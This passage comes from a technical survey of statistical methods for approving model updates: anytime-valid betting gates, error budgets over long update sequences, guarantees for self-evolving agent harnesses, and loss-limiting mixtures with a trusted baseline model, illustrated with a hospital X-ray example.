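Such evidence takes far more computing to collect. In Wu and colleagues' image experiment, comparing two checkpoints on 25,000 draws took about half a minute of computing, while training a single candidate took about 23 minutes. Each pair of training runs also changes the wealth very little. If the new procedure raises accuracy by 2.22 points in every pair, a difference of 0.0222, even a stake of 1 multiplies the wealth by only 1.0222 per pair. The wealth is about 1.9 after 30 pairs and takes 137 pairs to reach 20. Wu and colleagues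 had this problem in earlier experiments on small photographs, where 25 and 30 paired runs showed average gains of 2.35 and 2.22 points. They count neither gain as certified, because the lower confidence bounds were below zero.

The operator could bet more if it knew that the difference between two runs could never exceed, say, ten points, but it seldom has such a guarantee. Betting only on which procedure wins each pair would also make the wealth grow faster, but it would test whether a procedure wins more often, not whether it raises average accuracy. A procedure that gains half a point in nine runs out of ten and loses ten points in the other wins most comparisons but lowers average accuracy by 0.55 points.

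## Limiting errors over a long sequence of updates

When an operator runs the paired gate every month for years, each approval changes the incumbent that the next candidate has to beat. Errors can build up because useless candidates get more chances to pass and because small tolerated losses can add up (bio-creep).

### How tolerated losses add up

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied bio-creep in a setting where a manufacturer may propose any change and each round of testing uses data from new patients. They scored models on sensitivity, the share of sick patients a model flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged. They counted an update as acceptable if it improved at least one measure and worsened neither by more than a margin, which they set at five percentage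 points.

Creep is possible under this rule even though every acceptable update improves at least one measure. In the first simulation, each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the manufacturer alternated which measure declined. Each update was acceptable, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement.

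The table gives averages over 50 runs. The first simulation lasted 200 rounds and the second 100.

| Approval policy | Steady decline: updates approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: updates approved | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Test against the latest approved model | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| Test against the original model | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
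| Limit the bad approval count | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |
| Limit the bad approval ratio | 0.9 | 77.7% | 1.9 | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, testing only against the latest model led to a loss of about seven points. Testing only against the original model prevented that loss, but in the second simulation it let later models lose gains that earlier ones had made.

The last two policies treat creep as an error. Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new model is an unacceptable update to any model approved before it. The bad approval count is the expected number of such approvals in a moving window, here 15 rounds. To limit this count, the policy compares each proposal with all previously approved models, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first comparison the proposal fails. Each comparison can use the proposal's full error level, because a bad update can pass only if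 the policy wrongly accepts it against the first model to which it is an unacceptable update, and the chance of that error is at most that level.

The levels of all proposals in the window must add up to no more than the overall limit. With the 20% limit in these simulations, an even split would give each proposal a little over 1%. Once a proposal's test leaves the window, its share becomes available again.

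The bad approval ratio is the number of bad approvals divided by one plus the number of new benchmarks in the window. It suits an operator who accepts occasional mistakes if the model improves overall. A benchmark is an approved model that beats the previous benchmark on at least one measure and is no worse on the other. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks instead of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two nearly equal models. Their second policy limits the ratio of the expected number of bad approvals to the expected value of this denominator, and applies a similar limit to false benchmarks. Each new benchmark enlarges the budget for later tests.

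Neither policy made a bad approval in either simulation, but the proofs assume that the patient population stays constant. When Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that were worse on average but better at certain times, the count policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% when the model was never updated.

A moving window also limits only the rate of bad approvals, so their total can keep growing. With a 20% limit per 15 rounds, the expected number of bad approvals over 150 rounds can reach about two. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts might review the device thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

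### A guarantee for the whole sequence

Limiting the chance of even one false approval over the model's lifetime requires a fixed total error budget. Wu and colleagues set this total at δ and assign the kth test a level αₖ before its data arrive. The levels must add up to at most δ, whatever the test results.

Hₖ is the event that the kth candidate is no better than its incumbent, and Aₖ is the event that the gate approves it. Each test must be conditionally valid, meaning that a candidate no better than its incumbent passes with probability at most αₖ, given everything that happened before the test. A betting test on new cases meets this condition if it approves the candidate only when its wealth reaches 1/αₖ.

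The operator freezes both models before the test, so the history already determines whether Hₖ is true, although nobody knows the answer. Therefore

P(Hₖ and Aₖ) = E[1{Hₖ} × P(Aₖ | history)] ≤ E[αₖ],

where 1{Hₖ} is 1 if Hₖ is true and 0 otherwise. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

P(at least one false approval) ≤ E[α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …] ≤ δ.

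This proves that the family-wise error is at most δ. The proof does not require the tests to be independent. A developer can study the results of nine trials before deciding whether to propose a tenth candidate and how to design it. If every test also uses the same loss and the same distribution of cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ no update raises the incumbent's risk. Wu and colleagues present the theorem as a combination of established tools, not as a new statistical method.

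For a 5% limit and an unknown number of updates, the operator can use

αₖ = 0.05/[k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighboring terms cancel and the levels add up to 0.05. A single test at level 0.05 needs a wealth of 20, but here the first candidate needs 40 and the tenth needs 2,200.

The wait grows much more slowly than the threshold because a good candidate's wealth grows exponentially. The earlier candidate that wins 60% of the disputed cases has log growth of 0.0201 per pair, so the tenth test takes about (ln 2,200)/0.0201, or 382, pairs instead of 149. For the hospital, that means roughly 4,780 X-rays instead of 1,860. An operator who knows that exactly 20 candidates will come can test each at a level of 0.25%, which requires a wealth of 400 and about 298 pairs. The open-ended schedule requires less wealth than this for the first three candidates, the same for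 the fourth and more for the rest.

A trial uses up its level even if the candidate fails. In Wu and colleagues' image experiment, the two trials used 2.5 and 0.83 percentage points of a 5% error budget, although only the first led to an approval. Operators can use less of the budget by screening candidates on separate development data and opening trials only for promising ones.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 sequences of 40 proposals in each of four settings. With the shrinking levels, 0.15–0.20% of the sequences contained a false approval. With a constant 5% level for every test, 3.35–3.95% did. This is well below what twenty independent tests at that level could produce, partly because a quick screen on four observations stopped most of the useless candidates before they reached a test. At least 98.7% of the reduction achieved by the shrinking levels came from sequences whose only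 false approvals were of candidates exactly as good as the incumbent. The shrinking levels therefore prevented very little harm in these simulations, and they also rejected some useful updates.

### Limiting the share of false approvals

An operator who expects hundreds of updates may accept a few false approvals if most approvals are correct. They can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected fraction of approvals that are false. This fraction is defined as zero if the operator approves no updates.

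Alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008, treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test uses part of the budget, and each approval restores some of it. Statisticians call this budget alpha-wealth, but it is separate from the gambler's wealth, which measures evidence. The policy that limits the bad approval ratio is a form of alpha-investing that restores the budget only for new benchmarks. If a procedure uses up its budget without restoring any, eventually so little is left that almost no candidate can pass, a problem known as alpha-death.

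Xu and Ramdas published a method for e-values called e-LOND in 2024. The operator chooses an overall limit α and weights γ₁, γ₂, … that add up to at most 1. If R candidates have passed before test k, the level for that test is

αₖ = α × γₖ × (R + 1),

and the operator approves the candidate if its e-value eₖ is at least 1/αₖ.

Each approval makes the next test easier, but the limit still holds. Suppose the operator falsely approves candidate k. The sequence then has at least R + 1 approvals in the end, so this mistake adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the false share. The mistake happens only if eₖαₖ is at least 1, so its contribution is never more than

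eₖαₖ/(R + 1) = eₖ × α × γₖ.

The number of earlier approvals cancels out. Given the history, the e-value of a useless candidate has expected value at most 1, so the expected contribution is at most αγₖ. The expected contributions of all the tests add up to at most α. Gao and colleagues note that e-LOND allows any dependence among valid e-values, whereas many popular methods based on p-values rely on independence.

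The next table uses the weights 1/[k(k + 1)] and a limit of 5% for both kinds of error. The e-LOND columns assume that half of the earlier candidates, rounded down, passed. The waits are for a candidate that wins 60% of the disputed cases.

| Test | Family-wise limit: wealth needed | Family-wise limit: disputed pairs | e-LOND: wealth needed | e-LOND: disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40 | 183 | 40 | 183 |
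| 10th | 2,200 | 382 | 440 | 302 |
| 100th | 202,000 | 607 | 4,040 | 412 |
| 1,000th | 20,020,000 | 835 | 40,040 | 526 |

Controlling the false discovery rate shortens the waits but gives a weaker guarantee. A sequence with 100 approvals can contain about five false ones and still be consistent with a 5% false discovery rate, so at least one false approval may be almost certain. If every candidate is useless, any approval makes the false share 100%, so limiting the false discovery rate is the same as limiting the probability of any false approval. The false discovery rate also doesn't measure the size of a mistake, and the harm from one bad approval among twenty can exceed the combined benefit of the other nineteen.

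Alpha-investing usually controls a modified rate, the expected number of false approvals divided by one plus the expected number of approvals. Suppose that half of all sequences have a single approval, which is false, and the other half have 99 approvals, all genuine. The false discovery rate, which is the expected fraction of a sequence's approvals that are false, is 50%. The modified rate is only 0.5/51, or about 1%, because the genuine approvals in the second half raise the expected number of approvals to 50. An operator who runs only one sequence may care more about the false discovery rate.

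Whether an operator needs the stricter family-wise limit depends partly on how easily it can undo a mistake. Wu and colleagues argue that an operator can often restore an old checkpoint but cannot recover the resources already used or the opportunities that a different series of updates would have created.

### When approvals run out

A lifetime error budget can eventually stop improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if the significance levels have a finite sum and each trial can supply only a limited amount of new evidence, only finitely many candidates will ever pass, however many good ones the developer proposes.

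"Limited evidence" here means that no set of trial results is more than C times as likely under the actual distribution as under a reference distribution in which the candidate is no better than the incumbent, with the same C for every trial. The kth test approves the candidate with probability at most αₖ under the reference distribution, so it does so with probability at most Cαₖ under the actual one. Summing these bounds over an endless sequence of trials gives an expected number of approvals of at most Cδ. Because this expected number is finite, the number of approvals is finite with probability 1.

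For example, suppose each trial has at most 40 disputed cases and the gambler stakes 0.5. Even 40 straight wins produce a wealth of only about 11 million. The schedule above requires more than that from the 744th test onward, so no later candidate can pass. The proposition also covers tests that always keep some chance of approval. A chance that shrinks toward zero would not by itself end approvals. Independent events with probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on keep happening forever, because their probabilities have an infinite sum.

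The bound is too large to help predict when approvals will end. For a trial with 512 win-or-loss results, C can be as large as 2⁵¹², which puts the bound on the expected number of approvals above 10¹⁵⁰.

An operator can escape the conclusion by dropping one of its assumptions:

- **A fixed cap on evidence.** Later trials can be longer. If candidates keep winning 60% of the disputed cases, a trial of about 835 pairs gives the thousandth one a reasonable chance. If their advantages shrink as the model improves, the trials must grow much faster.
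- **Levels with a finite sum.** Under e-LOND, if a steady share of candidates passes, the levels fall roughly in proportion to 1/k and their sum has no limit. A moving window has the same effect. Either choice gives up the lifetime limit on family-wise error, as does restarting the budget without a new proof. Wu and colleagues point out that lifetime control does not require a finite sum in every possible procedure, so other methods may avoid this trade.
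- **New evidence for every trial.** Several candidates might share evidence, for instance if they are similar to one another. The operator would need a separate proof that the shared test is valid.
- **Bounded likelihood ratios.** Some evidence is conclusive, such as the scores of two consistent models on every item in a fixed pool.

### SEA and the problem of self-caused drift

Three preprints from 2026 propose ways to control long series of updates in self-modifying agents, and they differ in how much they prove.

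*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* describes SEA, an architecture built around a frozen language model. The agent can change a small component that chooses among written strategy instructions, and it can edit its harness (its prompts, tools, memory and other surrounding software). For harness edits, SEA extends Wu and colleagues' gate and its shrinking levels. Sengupta keeps the family-wise limit because he treats an accepted edit as irreversible.

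SEA widens its confidence intervals to allow for the drift its own edits cause, on the assumption that the shift is at most a constant times the size of the edit. An edit to a prompt or tool has no natural size, however, so SEA estimates the edit's effect from the rewards the agent earns in use. Sengupta proves no new bounds, so the limit on family-wise error remains a conjecture in this setting.

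The main experiment used 52 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With SEA's additional mechanisms, GLM 5.2 solved 28 tasks instead of 24, and a GPT model solved 34 instead of 29. These were single runs without the gate for harness edits, so the gains are evidence for SEA's search methods, such as having the model write tests that reproduce a bug, but they don't show whether the gate controls errors.

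### Safe Harness and guaranteed total gains

The trajectory theorem limits the chance of a wrong approval but does not establish how much the model has improved. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the amount of improvement for agents with a fixed language model and a changing harness. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of this paper as Safe Harness.

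The method separates the tasks that the current agent fails from those it handles successfully. Let Z be the failure rate, L the contribution of the failed tasks to the overall gain, and D the average absolute change in score on the successful tasks. In the worst case, every change on the successful tasks is a loss, so the overall gain is at least

L − (1 − Z) × D.

Suppose the agent fails 30% of its tasks. If a new harness raises the overall score by 10 points through its results on those tasks, and changes scores on the other 70% by at most 5 points on average, the total gain is at least 10 − 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 points. The approval rule estimates these quantities from sampled tasks, subtracts allowances for estimation error, and adopts the new harness only if the lower bound on the gain is still positive.

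Cai and colleagues prove that each step has at most a chosen probability of adopting a harness whose true gain is below the guaranteed amount. If the chosen probabilities for all steps add up to 5%, then with probability at least 95% the final agent beats the original by at least the sum of the guaranteed gains. The steps may depend on one another, as in the trajectory theorem. The guarantee rules out bio-creep in the overall score, though some individual tasks may still get worse.

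The proof assumes that the scoring rule and the distribution of user tasks stay fixed, and that the operator uses new reference data after each adoption. If the distribution drifts, a second theorem subtracts the accumulated drift from the guaranteed gain. If the updates themselves change what users ask for, the operator must bound that change before deployment, which may be hard.

The rule also cannot approve further improvements once the failure rate is low enough. If each task either succeeds or fails and the rule allows an average change of 5 points on successful tasks, the limit is a failure rate of about 4.8%. Below that, even fixing every remaining failure would gain less than the loss the rule allows for. Cai and colleagues' alternative rule measures each candidate's actual losses on the successful tasks and can approve improvements past this limit. However, they prove that in the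 worst case the expected number of test runs must grow at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the remaining gap to a perfect score.

In a test of the approach on DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, only 2 of 288 generated changes passed validation, although a later audit found that roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the changes met the target, depending on how the agent generated them. Two adoptions are too few to show whether guaranteed gains accumulate over a long sequence.

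### TRUST and a tolerated share of bad updates

TRUST, a method from Gao and colleagues, sets a more permissive target by limiting the false evolution rate, the expected share of accepted updates that perform worse than the agent they replace by at least a chosen tolerance.

TRUST uses a method related to e-LOND. In each round it spends a fraction of the remaining budget and multiplies that amount by one plus the number of earlier approvals to get the test's level. If a limit of 30% were spread evenly over 30 rounds, the first candidate would need a wealth of 100 to be approved, and a candidate tested after four approvals would need 20. A language model reads the proposed change and the feedback from earlier rounds, then recommends spending more or less on the test. It does this before the validation results arrive, so the limit holds even if poor advice wastes some of the budget.

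TRUST draws its test questions from a fixed pool and returns them after each round, so the proposer may learn from questions that later candidates will face. The guarantee depends on Gao and colleagues' assumption that the advantage from this reuse is bounded. In their main experiments, they assume that a candidate at the edge of the 10-point tolerance would still appear to lose at least 8 points on reused questions. The test requires extra evidence in proportion to the chance that the next question is reused. A prompt that contained the answers to those questions could easily violate the assumption.

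The experiments covered question answering, reading comprehension and programming, each with two language models. Over five runs of 30 rounds in each of the six settings, an average of 2.78% of TRUST's accepted updates failed to improve the agent, counting even the smallest losses. In all six settings, TRUST finished with higher scores than PACE, which limits errors only for each candidate separately. One version of Wu and colleagues' gate accepted no updates, and the other accepted three across all its runs. The comparison favors TRUST in one respect, because TRUST is allowed to accept a slightly worse candidate, while the other gates, as published, require evidence of a strict improvement.

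These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. With a limit of 30% and a tolerance of 10 points, five successive updates that each lost 9 points would include no errors by TRUST's definition, but the total loss would be 45 points. The theorem therefore does not rule out bio-creep, and Gao and colleagues' lower bound on the final gain subtracts such tolerated losses.

On one set of questions with one model, 23.33% of the updates that TRUST accepted without correcting for reuse were not improvements. The share fell to 10% with the standard correction and to zero with a correction three times as strong. Gao and colleagues have no method for determining from the data how strong the correction needs to be.

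## Mixtures that protect a trusted model

A gate limits the chance of approving a bad candidate, but not the damage that candidate does after approval. A baseline mixture uses the same evidence to gradually change the candidate's share of the decisions, which limits the total expected loss on any sequence of outcomes.

### Turning wealth into a share of the decisions

*Exploiting easy data in online optimization* (Sani, Neu and Lazaric, 2014) introduced (A,B)-Prod, an algorithm that combines a learner A with a benchmark B. Here A is the candidate and B is the incumbent. The operator chooses a rate η between 0 and 1/2 and proceeds as follows.

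1. Give the incumbent a weight of 1 − η and the candidate a weight of η.
2. On each case, let the candidate decide with probability equal to its share of the total weight. Otherwise, the incumbent decides.
3. Score both models on the case and compute X, the incumbent's loss minus the candidate's loss.
4. Multiply the candidate's weight by 1 + ηX and leave the incumbent's weight unchanged.

The multiplier in the last step is the gambler's wealth formula with a constant stake of η. If W is the wealth of a gambler who always stakes η, the candidate's weight is ηW and its share of the decisions is

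ηW/(1 − η + ηW).

With η = 0.2, the candidate starts with 20% of the hospital's X-rays. After the 45 wins and 35 losses in the hospital's record, the wealth is 1.48 and the candidate's share is 27%. Its share reaches half when the wealth reaches 4. If the candidate wins 60% of the disputed pairs, the log wealth grows by 0.0201 per pair, so on the average path the wealth reaches 4 after (ln 4)/0.0201, or about 69, disputed pairs, which takes about 860 X-rays. When the wealth reaches 20, where a gate would approve the candidate, its share is 83%.

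A share of one half is weak evidence that the candidate is better. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who bets on a useless candidate has up to a 25% chance of reaching a wealth of 4 at some point. Such mistakes are acceptable because the mixture limits the harm they can do.

### Why the incumbent's record is safe

The proof follows the total weight V, which starts at 1. Suppose the candidate's share on a case is s. The mixture's expected loss on that case is then lower than the incumbent's by sX, or higher if X is negative. The update multiplies the total weight by 1 + ηsX. Since ln(1 + x) is never more than x, after any number of cases

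ln V ≤ η × (s₁X₁ + s₂X₂ + …) = ηG,

where G is the incumbent's total loss minus the mixture's expected total loss. The candidate's weight cannot be negative, so V is at least the incumbent's weight, 1 − η. Therefore ηG ≥ ln(1 − η), which means that

mixture's expected loss − incumbent's loss ≤ (1/η) × ln(1/(1 − η)).

The right-hand side is 1.12 for η = 0.2 and rises to 2 ln 2, or 1.39, for η = 0.5. With 0/1 losses, the hospital can expect at most 1.39 more errors than the incumbent would have made on the same X-rays, however many there are. The proof assumes nothing about how the X-rays arise, so an opponent could even choose them after studying all past decisions, as long as the random choice of model for the current case stays hidden until the outcome is fixed. The limit applies to the expected number of errors, and the actual number also depends on which cases the candidate receives.

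If a candidate loses every disputed case at η = 0.2, its share falls from 20% to 16.7% after one loss and 13.8% after two, so the expected extra errors total only about 1.10 even over an endless run. If a candidate wins for a while and then starts to lose, its larger share means each loss adds more expected errors, but the total it adds can exceed the total it saved earlier by at most 1.12.

The benchmark can be any strategy, including one that learns. When a second candidate arrives, the hospital can therefore treat the existing mixture as the trusted model and combine the new candidate with it. Each combination adds at most 1.12 expected errors at η = 0.2, so 20 candidates would add at most about 22 expected errors to the original model's total. The hospital would have to keep all 21 models running.

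### What the protection costs

The price of this protection is a weaker guarantee against the candidate. The total weight is also at least the candidate's own weight, and a similar argument shows that, with 0/1 losses, the mixture's expected loss exceeds the candidate's by at most

ηN + (1/η) × ln(1/η),

where N is the number of disputed cases. A small η reduces the first term but enlarges the second, because the candidate starts with less weight and gains it more slowly. The table shows how the choice of η affects both sides. Waits are in disputed pairs on the average path.

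| η, also the starting share | Most extra expected errors against the incumbent | Wait for half the decisions, 60% wins | Wait for half the decisions, 56.25% wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.02 | 441 | 756 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 146 | 292 |
| 0.2 | 1.12 | 69 | 281 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | starts at half, then falls | starts at half, then falls |

The choice of η barely affects the protection but greatly affects how quickly the mixture shifts toward the candidate. Sani and colleagues suggest η = ½√((ln C)/C), where C is an upper limit on the incumbent's total loss. The mixture's loss then exceeds the candidate's by at most 2√(C ln C). For 10,000 X-rays and an incumbent that errs on 10.5% of them, C is 1,050, η is about 0.04 and the bound is 171 errors. A candidate with an error rate one percentage point lower would save only 100 errors, so the bound does not ensure that the hospital gets any of the benefit.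 With this η, the candidate would need about 9,400 X-rays to reach the point where it makes half the decisions.

On ordinary data with a well-chosen η, the mixture makes far fewer extra errors than the bound allows, because the bound has to cover every possible sequence. If the candidate wins 60% of disputed cases and η is 0.2, the mixture makes roughly 25 more errors on average than the candidate alone, however long it runs. A gate with the same stake makes about 30 more, because the incumbent keeps every decision for about 149 disputed pairs and makes an average of 0.2 more errors per pair than the candidate. The mixture also caps the expected damage when the candidate is bad, but it exposes patients to the candidate from the first day.

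The form of the multiplier affects how far the mixture can fall behind the incumbent. Hedge, a popular alternative, multiplies the weight by e^(ηX), so a win followed by a loss returns the weight to its starting value. Suppose wins and losses alternate, with η = 0.2. Under Hedge, the candidate has 20% of the decisions whenever it wins and 23.4% whenever it loses, so the mixture makes 0.034 more errors than the incumbent per pair of results. After 1,000 disputed cases, the excess is 17 errors, and it keeps growing. Under (A,B)-Prod, a win and a loss together multiply the weight by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the candidate's share shrinks and the excess stays below 1.12 errors. Sani and colleagues point out that any rule based only on the difference in total losses has the same problem as Hedge.

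They tested the algorithm on four artificial sequences of 2,000 steps, each with two options. (A,B)-Prod always finished close to the better of the two strategies it combined, while the version with exponential weights failed to benefit from the better strategy in two of the four. Their main purpose was the reverse of the hospital's, to protect an opportunistic strategy that does very well on easy data while using a cautious learning algorithm as A in case the data turned out to be hard. A more recent use, in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the hospital's. It sets always bidding zero as the benchmark in repeated auctions, which limits how much a manipulative seller can extract from the bidder.

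(A,B)-Prod's limit on extra loss stays constant against the incumbent but grows with the amount of data against the candidate, so the operator has to choose in advance which option to protect. This is a weakness when the operator knows nothing about either option, but here the incumbent has a record and the candidate does not. In *Learning The Best Expert Efficiently*, Anderson and Leith (2019) describe another way to combine options, which gives one of them all the decisions once its lead in total loss is on the order of the square root of the number of cases. After 10,000 X-rays, that would be on the order of 100 errors.

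### L2A and the option to abstain

(A,B)-Prod protects only against doing much worse than the incumbent. If the patients change and the incumbent's error rate doubles, a mixture that stays within 1.12 errors of it still does badly. The preprint *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) instead uses abstention as the fallback. The system can decline to make a prediction, for instance by sending the case to a doctor, and incur a fixed penalty δ that doesn't rise when the data drift.

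Feng's method, L2A (learning to approve), mixes approval strategies instead of models. In each period the developer proposes a new version, and each strategy assigns a share of the decisions to each version proposed so far and to abstention. One strategy always abstains and serves as the fail-safe. A second approves every new version at once, a third tests each version statistically, and a fourth shifts weight according to recent losses. L2A starts by weighting all strategies equally. After each period it multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−λ × loss), where loss is the strategy's average loss on the latest batch of labeled cases and λ is a learning rate. The deployed system combines the strategies in proportion to their weights.

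A classical result for this kind of weighting limits the average risk over T periods with m strategies to

(λδ + (ln m)/T)/(1 − e^(−λ)).

The fail-safe always abstains, so it loses δ in every period, and the mixture cannot do much worse than any strategy it contains. With 10 strategies, 50 periods and δ = 0.15, the best choice of λ is about 0.7, which limits the mixture's average loss to 0.30 per period, twice the fail-safe's loss.

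Feng tightens this bound by assuming that drift is limited. The risk of any model the developer might propose may differ by at most V between the current period and the average of the last few periods. Changes within V may respond to the operator's approvals. The operator also excludes versions whose estimated risk is too high. With V = 0.30 and unlimited monitoring data, the new bound gives the same risk limit of 0.30 with a learning rate nearly three times as large, so good updates gain weight sooner. The operator has to know V in advance, and the bound covers the expected average over all periods, so risk in a single period can be much higher.

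Each simulation run had 50 periods of 75 labeled cases. Feng set δ equal to the initial model's risk and allowed the average risk to exceed it by up to 60%. The four settings were shifts timed to defeat the statistical tests, small frequent shifts, stable data with improving versions, and stable data with mostly harmful versions. Repeated tests did well on stable data and badly when shifts were timed to defeat them, while the strategy based on recent losses did the opposite. A version of L2A with 12 strategies matched or beat the best of the four simple strategies in every setting.

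Feng then replayed two sets of real records. The first came from more than 40,000 intensive-care patients treated between 2009 and 2019, and the task was to predict death in the hospital. Each abstention counted as a loss of 0.10, and the developer retrained the model every quarter. The original model's risk rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Approving every version blindly gave the lowest average risk, 0.075, while L2A and repeated testing each gave about 0.08. L2A gradually shifted weight toward blind approval, which would be reckless as a fixed policy but was safer in a mixture with a fail-safe. The hospital had shifted the dates at random to protect patients' privacy, which probably hid some of the drift.

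In the second set, a model predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews written between 2008 and 2018, and the developer proposed a new version every month. A model trained on reviews from January 2008 and never updated started with an average error of 0.85 stars and ended at 1.15, worse than the abstention cost of 1. Repeated testing did best, and L2A did almost as well. Fairly quick approval works well on both sets, so they provide little evidence about how L2A behaves when most updates are bad, and the main evidence for that case comes from the simulations.

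### COMPASS-Hedge and its logarithmic price

(A,B)-Prod protects the incumbent and has a reasonable worst-case guarantee against the candidate, but that guarantee doesn't automatically improve when the data are easy. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, a preprint by Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), presents COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm meant to stay close to a trusted baseline while also competing with the best option on adversarial data and finding the best option quickly when the cases are independent draws from one distribution.

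The algorithm divides decisions between the baseline and a Hedge learner that chooses among all the options. It keeps a budget R, its current estimate of how much regret the learner will have, and starts the learner's share at 1/R. It doubles the share and restarts the learner only after the baseline has fallen behind the best option by more than 2R. If the learner's own regret exceeds R, the algorithm at least doubles the budget and resets the learner's share to a small value.

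Each increase in the learner's share therefore follows a period in which the mixture did well against the baseline. While the share is below 1, the mixture can lose at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ to the baseline in phase k, and it gains at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 2 over the baseline if it completes the phase. In the fifth phase, for example, the mixture could lose 16, but it gained at least 7 in total over the first four, so its overall loss is at most 9. The limit on the overall loss grows by 2 per phase. The number of budgets and the number of phases for each budget both grow with the logarithm of T, the number of cases.

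For K options, Hu and colleagues prove the following limits on expected regret, leaving out constant factors:

- log²T against the baseline, on any data;
- √(T log K) × log²T against the best single option on adversarial data;
- (log K × log²T)/Δ against the best option when the cases are independent, where Δ is the difference in risk between the best option and the next best.

The adversarial limit holds only if past decisions have a limited effect on later losses. The last limit requires a single best option, so it doesn't apply when a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent.

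The logarithms are large at the scale of a hospital. For 10,000 cases, log²T is about 85 before any constant factor, compared with 1.12 for (A,B)-Prod at η = 0.2. The square root of 10,000 is only 100, so the protection looks close to constant only over much longer runs. With two options and a difference in risk of one percentage point, the limit on regret for independent data is about 5,900, although using the worse model for all 10,000 cases would add only 100 errors. These formulas describe how regret grows in the long run and are of little use to the hospital for a trial of this length.

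Hu and colleagues attribute the extra logarithms to guessing the scale of regret without knowing which kind of data will arrive. An operator who needs baseline protection can avoid them by giving up either adversarial robustness or speed on independent data. Hu and colleagues don't know whether a single method can provide all three without the extra logarithms, but they suggest that an update like the one in (A,B)-Prod might.

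The experiments with COMPASS-Hedge used a simulated game and daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024. On the stock data, the algorithm stayed close to a fund tracking the index, while ordinary Hedge fell well behind. It also kept up better than Hedge with Nvidia, the best single stock in hindsight. Neither test involved replacing one machine-learning model with another.

### Conformal Policy Control

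Dividing cases between two models is a coarse way to limit risk when the new model is safe in most respects and risky in a few. The method in *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the new model action by action. It applies to policies, which are rules that give each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy because it gives each possible answer a probability.

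The operator caps the new policy's probability of each action at β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a medical assistant can give three replies to a question. The safe policy chooses them with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and the new policy with 30%, 20% and 50%. With β = 2, the caps are 160%, 30% and 10%, so only the third reply exceeds its cap. After rescaling, the probabilities are 50%, 33% and 17%. The third reply is now about three times as likely as under the safe policy, down from ten times under the new policy. A very small β reproduces the safe policy, while a very large one leaves the new policy unchanged.

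The operator chooses β using records of outcomes under the safe policy. If the capped policy would take an action three times as often as the safe policy did, each recorded instance of that action counts three times. This weighting estimates the capped policy's risk before deployment. The calculation also includes one imaginary case with the worst possible loss, to allow for the next outcome. The operator starts with a small β and raises it until the estimated risk would exceed the chosen limit α. Later rounds can also use data from the policies deployed since.

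For a loss between 0 and B, Prinster and colleagues prove that the deployed policy's expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration case were replaced. With a limit of 10%, a loss between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, the guarantee is 14.5%. The proof assumes that the safe policy really meets the limit, that the mix of situations stays the same, and that the operator can calculate each policy's probability for each action. It also requires exact weights for the calibration data, which are too slow to compute, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't strictly cover.

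In one experiment, a model chose which data to collect next in three regression problems, with a limit of 20% on choices that broke a constraint. The method kept violations at the limit, and in some cases predictions were better than without control. In another experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters designed artificial sequences that imitate problems in protein engineering. Without control, more than 80% of its designs soon became unusable. Limiting the share of unusable designs to somewhat above 60% slightly improved the final designs, because the model wasted fewer trials. Those limits are far too loose for a medical product, so the experiment is better evidence that adjusting the limit controls the model's error rate than that the model can operate safely. A third experiment, on false claims in medical answers, tested a related method that filters a model's claims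 and leaves its policy unchanged.

### Scoring both models

(A,B)-Prod requires both models' losses on every case, including the loss of the model that did not decide. The hospital can provide these because it runs both models on every X-ray and can compare each output with the radiologist's answer. A bank often cannot, because if one fraud model would block a payment and the other would allow it, blocking the payment may leave the bank with no way to learn whether it was genuine. Feng excludes software that predicts the effect of a treatment for the same reason, since nobody observes what would have happened to the patient without the treatment.

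No formula fully replaces the missing scores. An operator who sees only the acting model's loss can learn about the candidate only by using it. If the candidate would make one extra error in every ten cases, an allowance of 1.12 extra errors covers only about 11 trials, too few to tell a bad candidate from a good one. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that, with this kind of feedback, keeping regret constant against a fixed baseline in the worst case forces regret against some other option to grow in proportion to the number of cases. Sani and colleagues show that seeing both the acting model's loss and the other model's loss each round is enough, and leave the one-loss case open.

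Conformal Policy Control can start from the safe policy's records alone, but the safe policy must have tried the relevant actions at least sometimes. An X-ray model that always gives the same flag for the same image leaves no record of the opposite flag for that image. The operator could make the safe policy choose at random occasionally, but this would do some harm to patients.

### When one decision affects the next case

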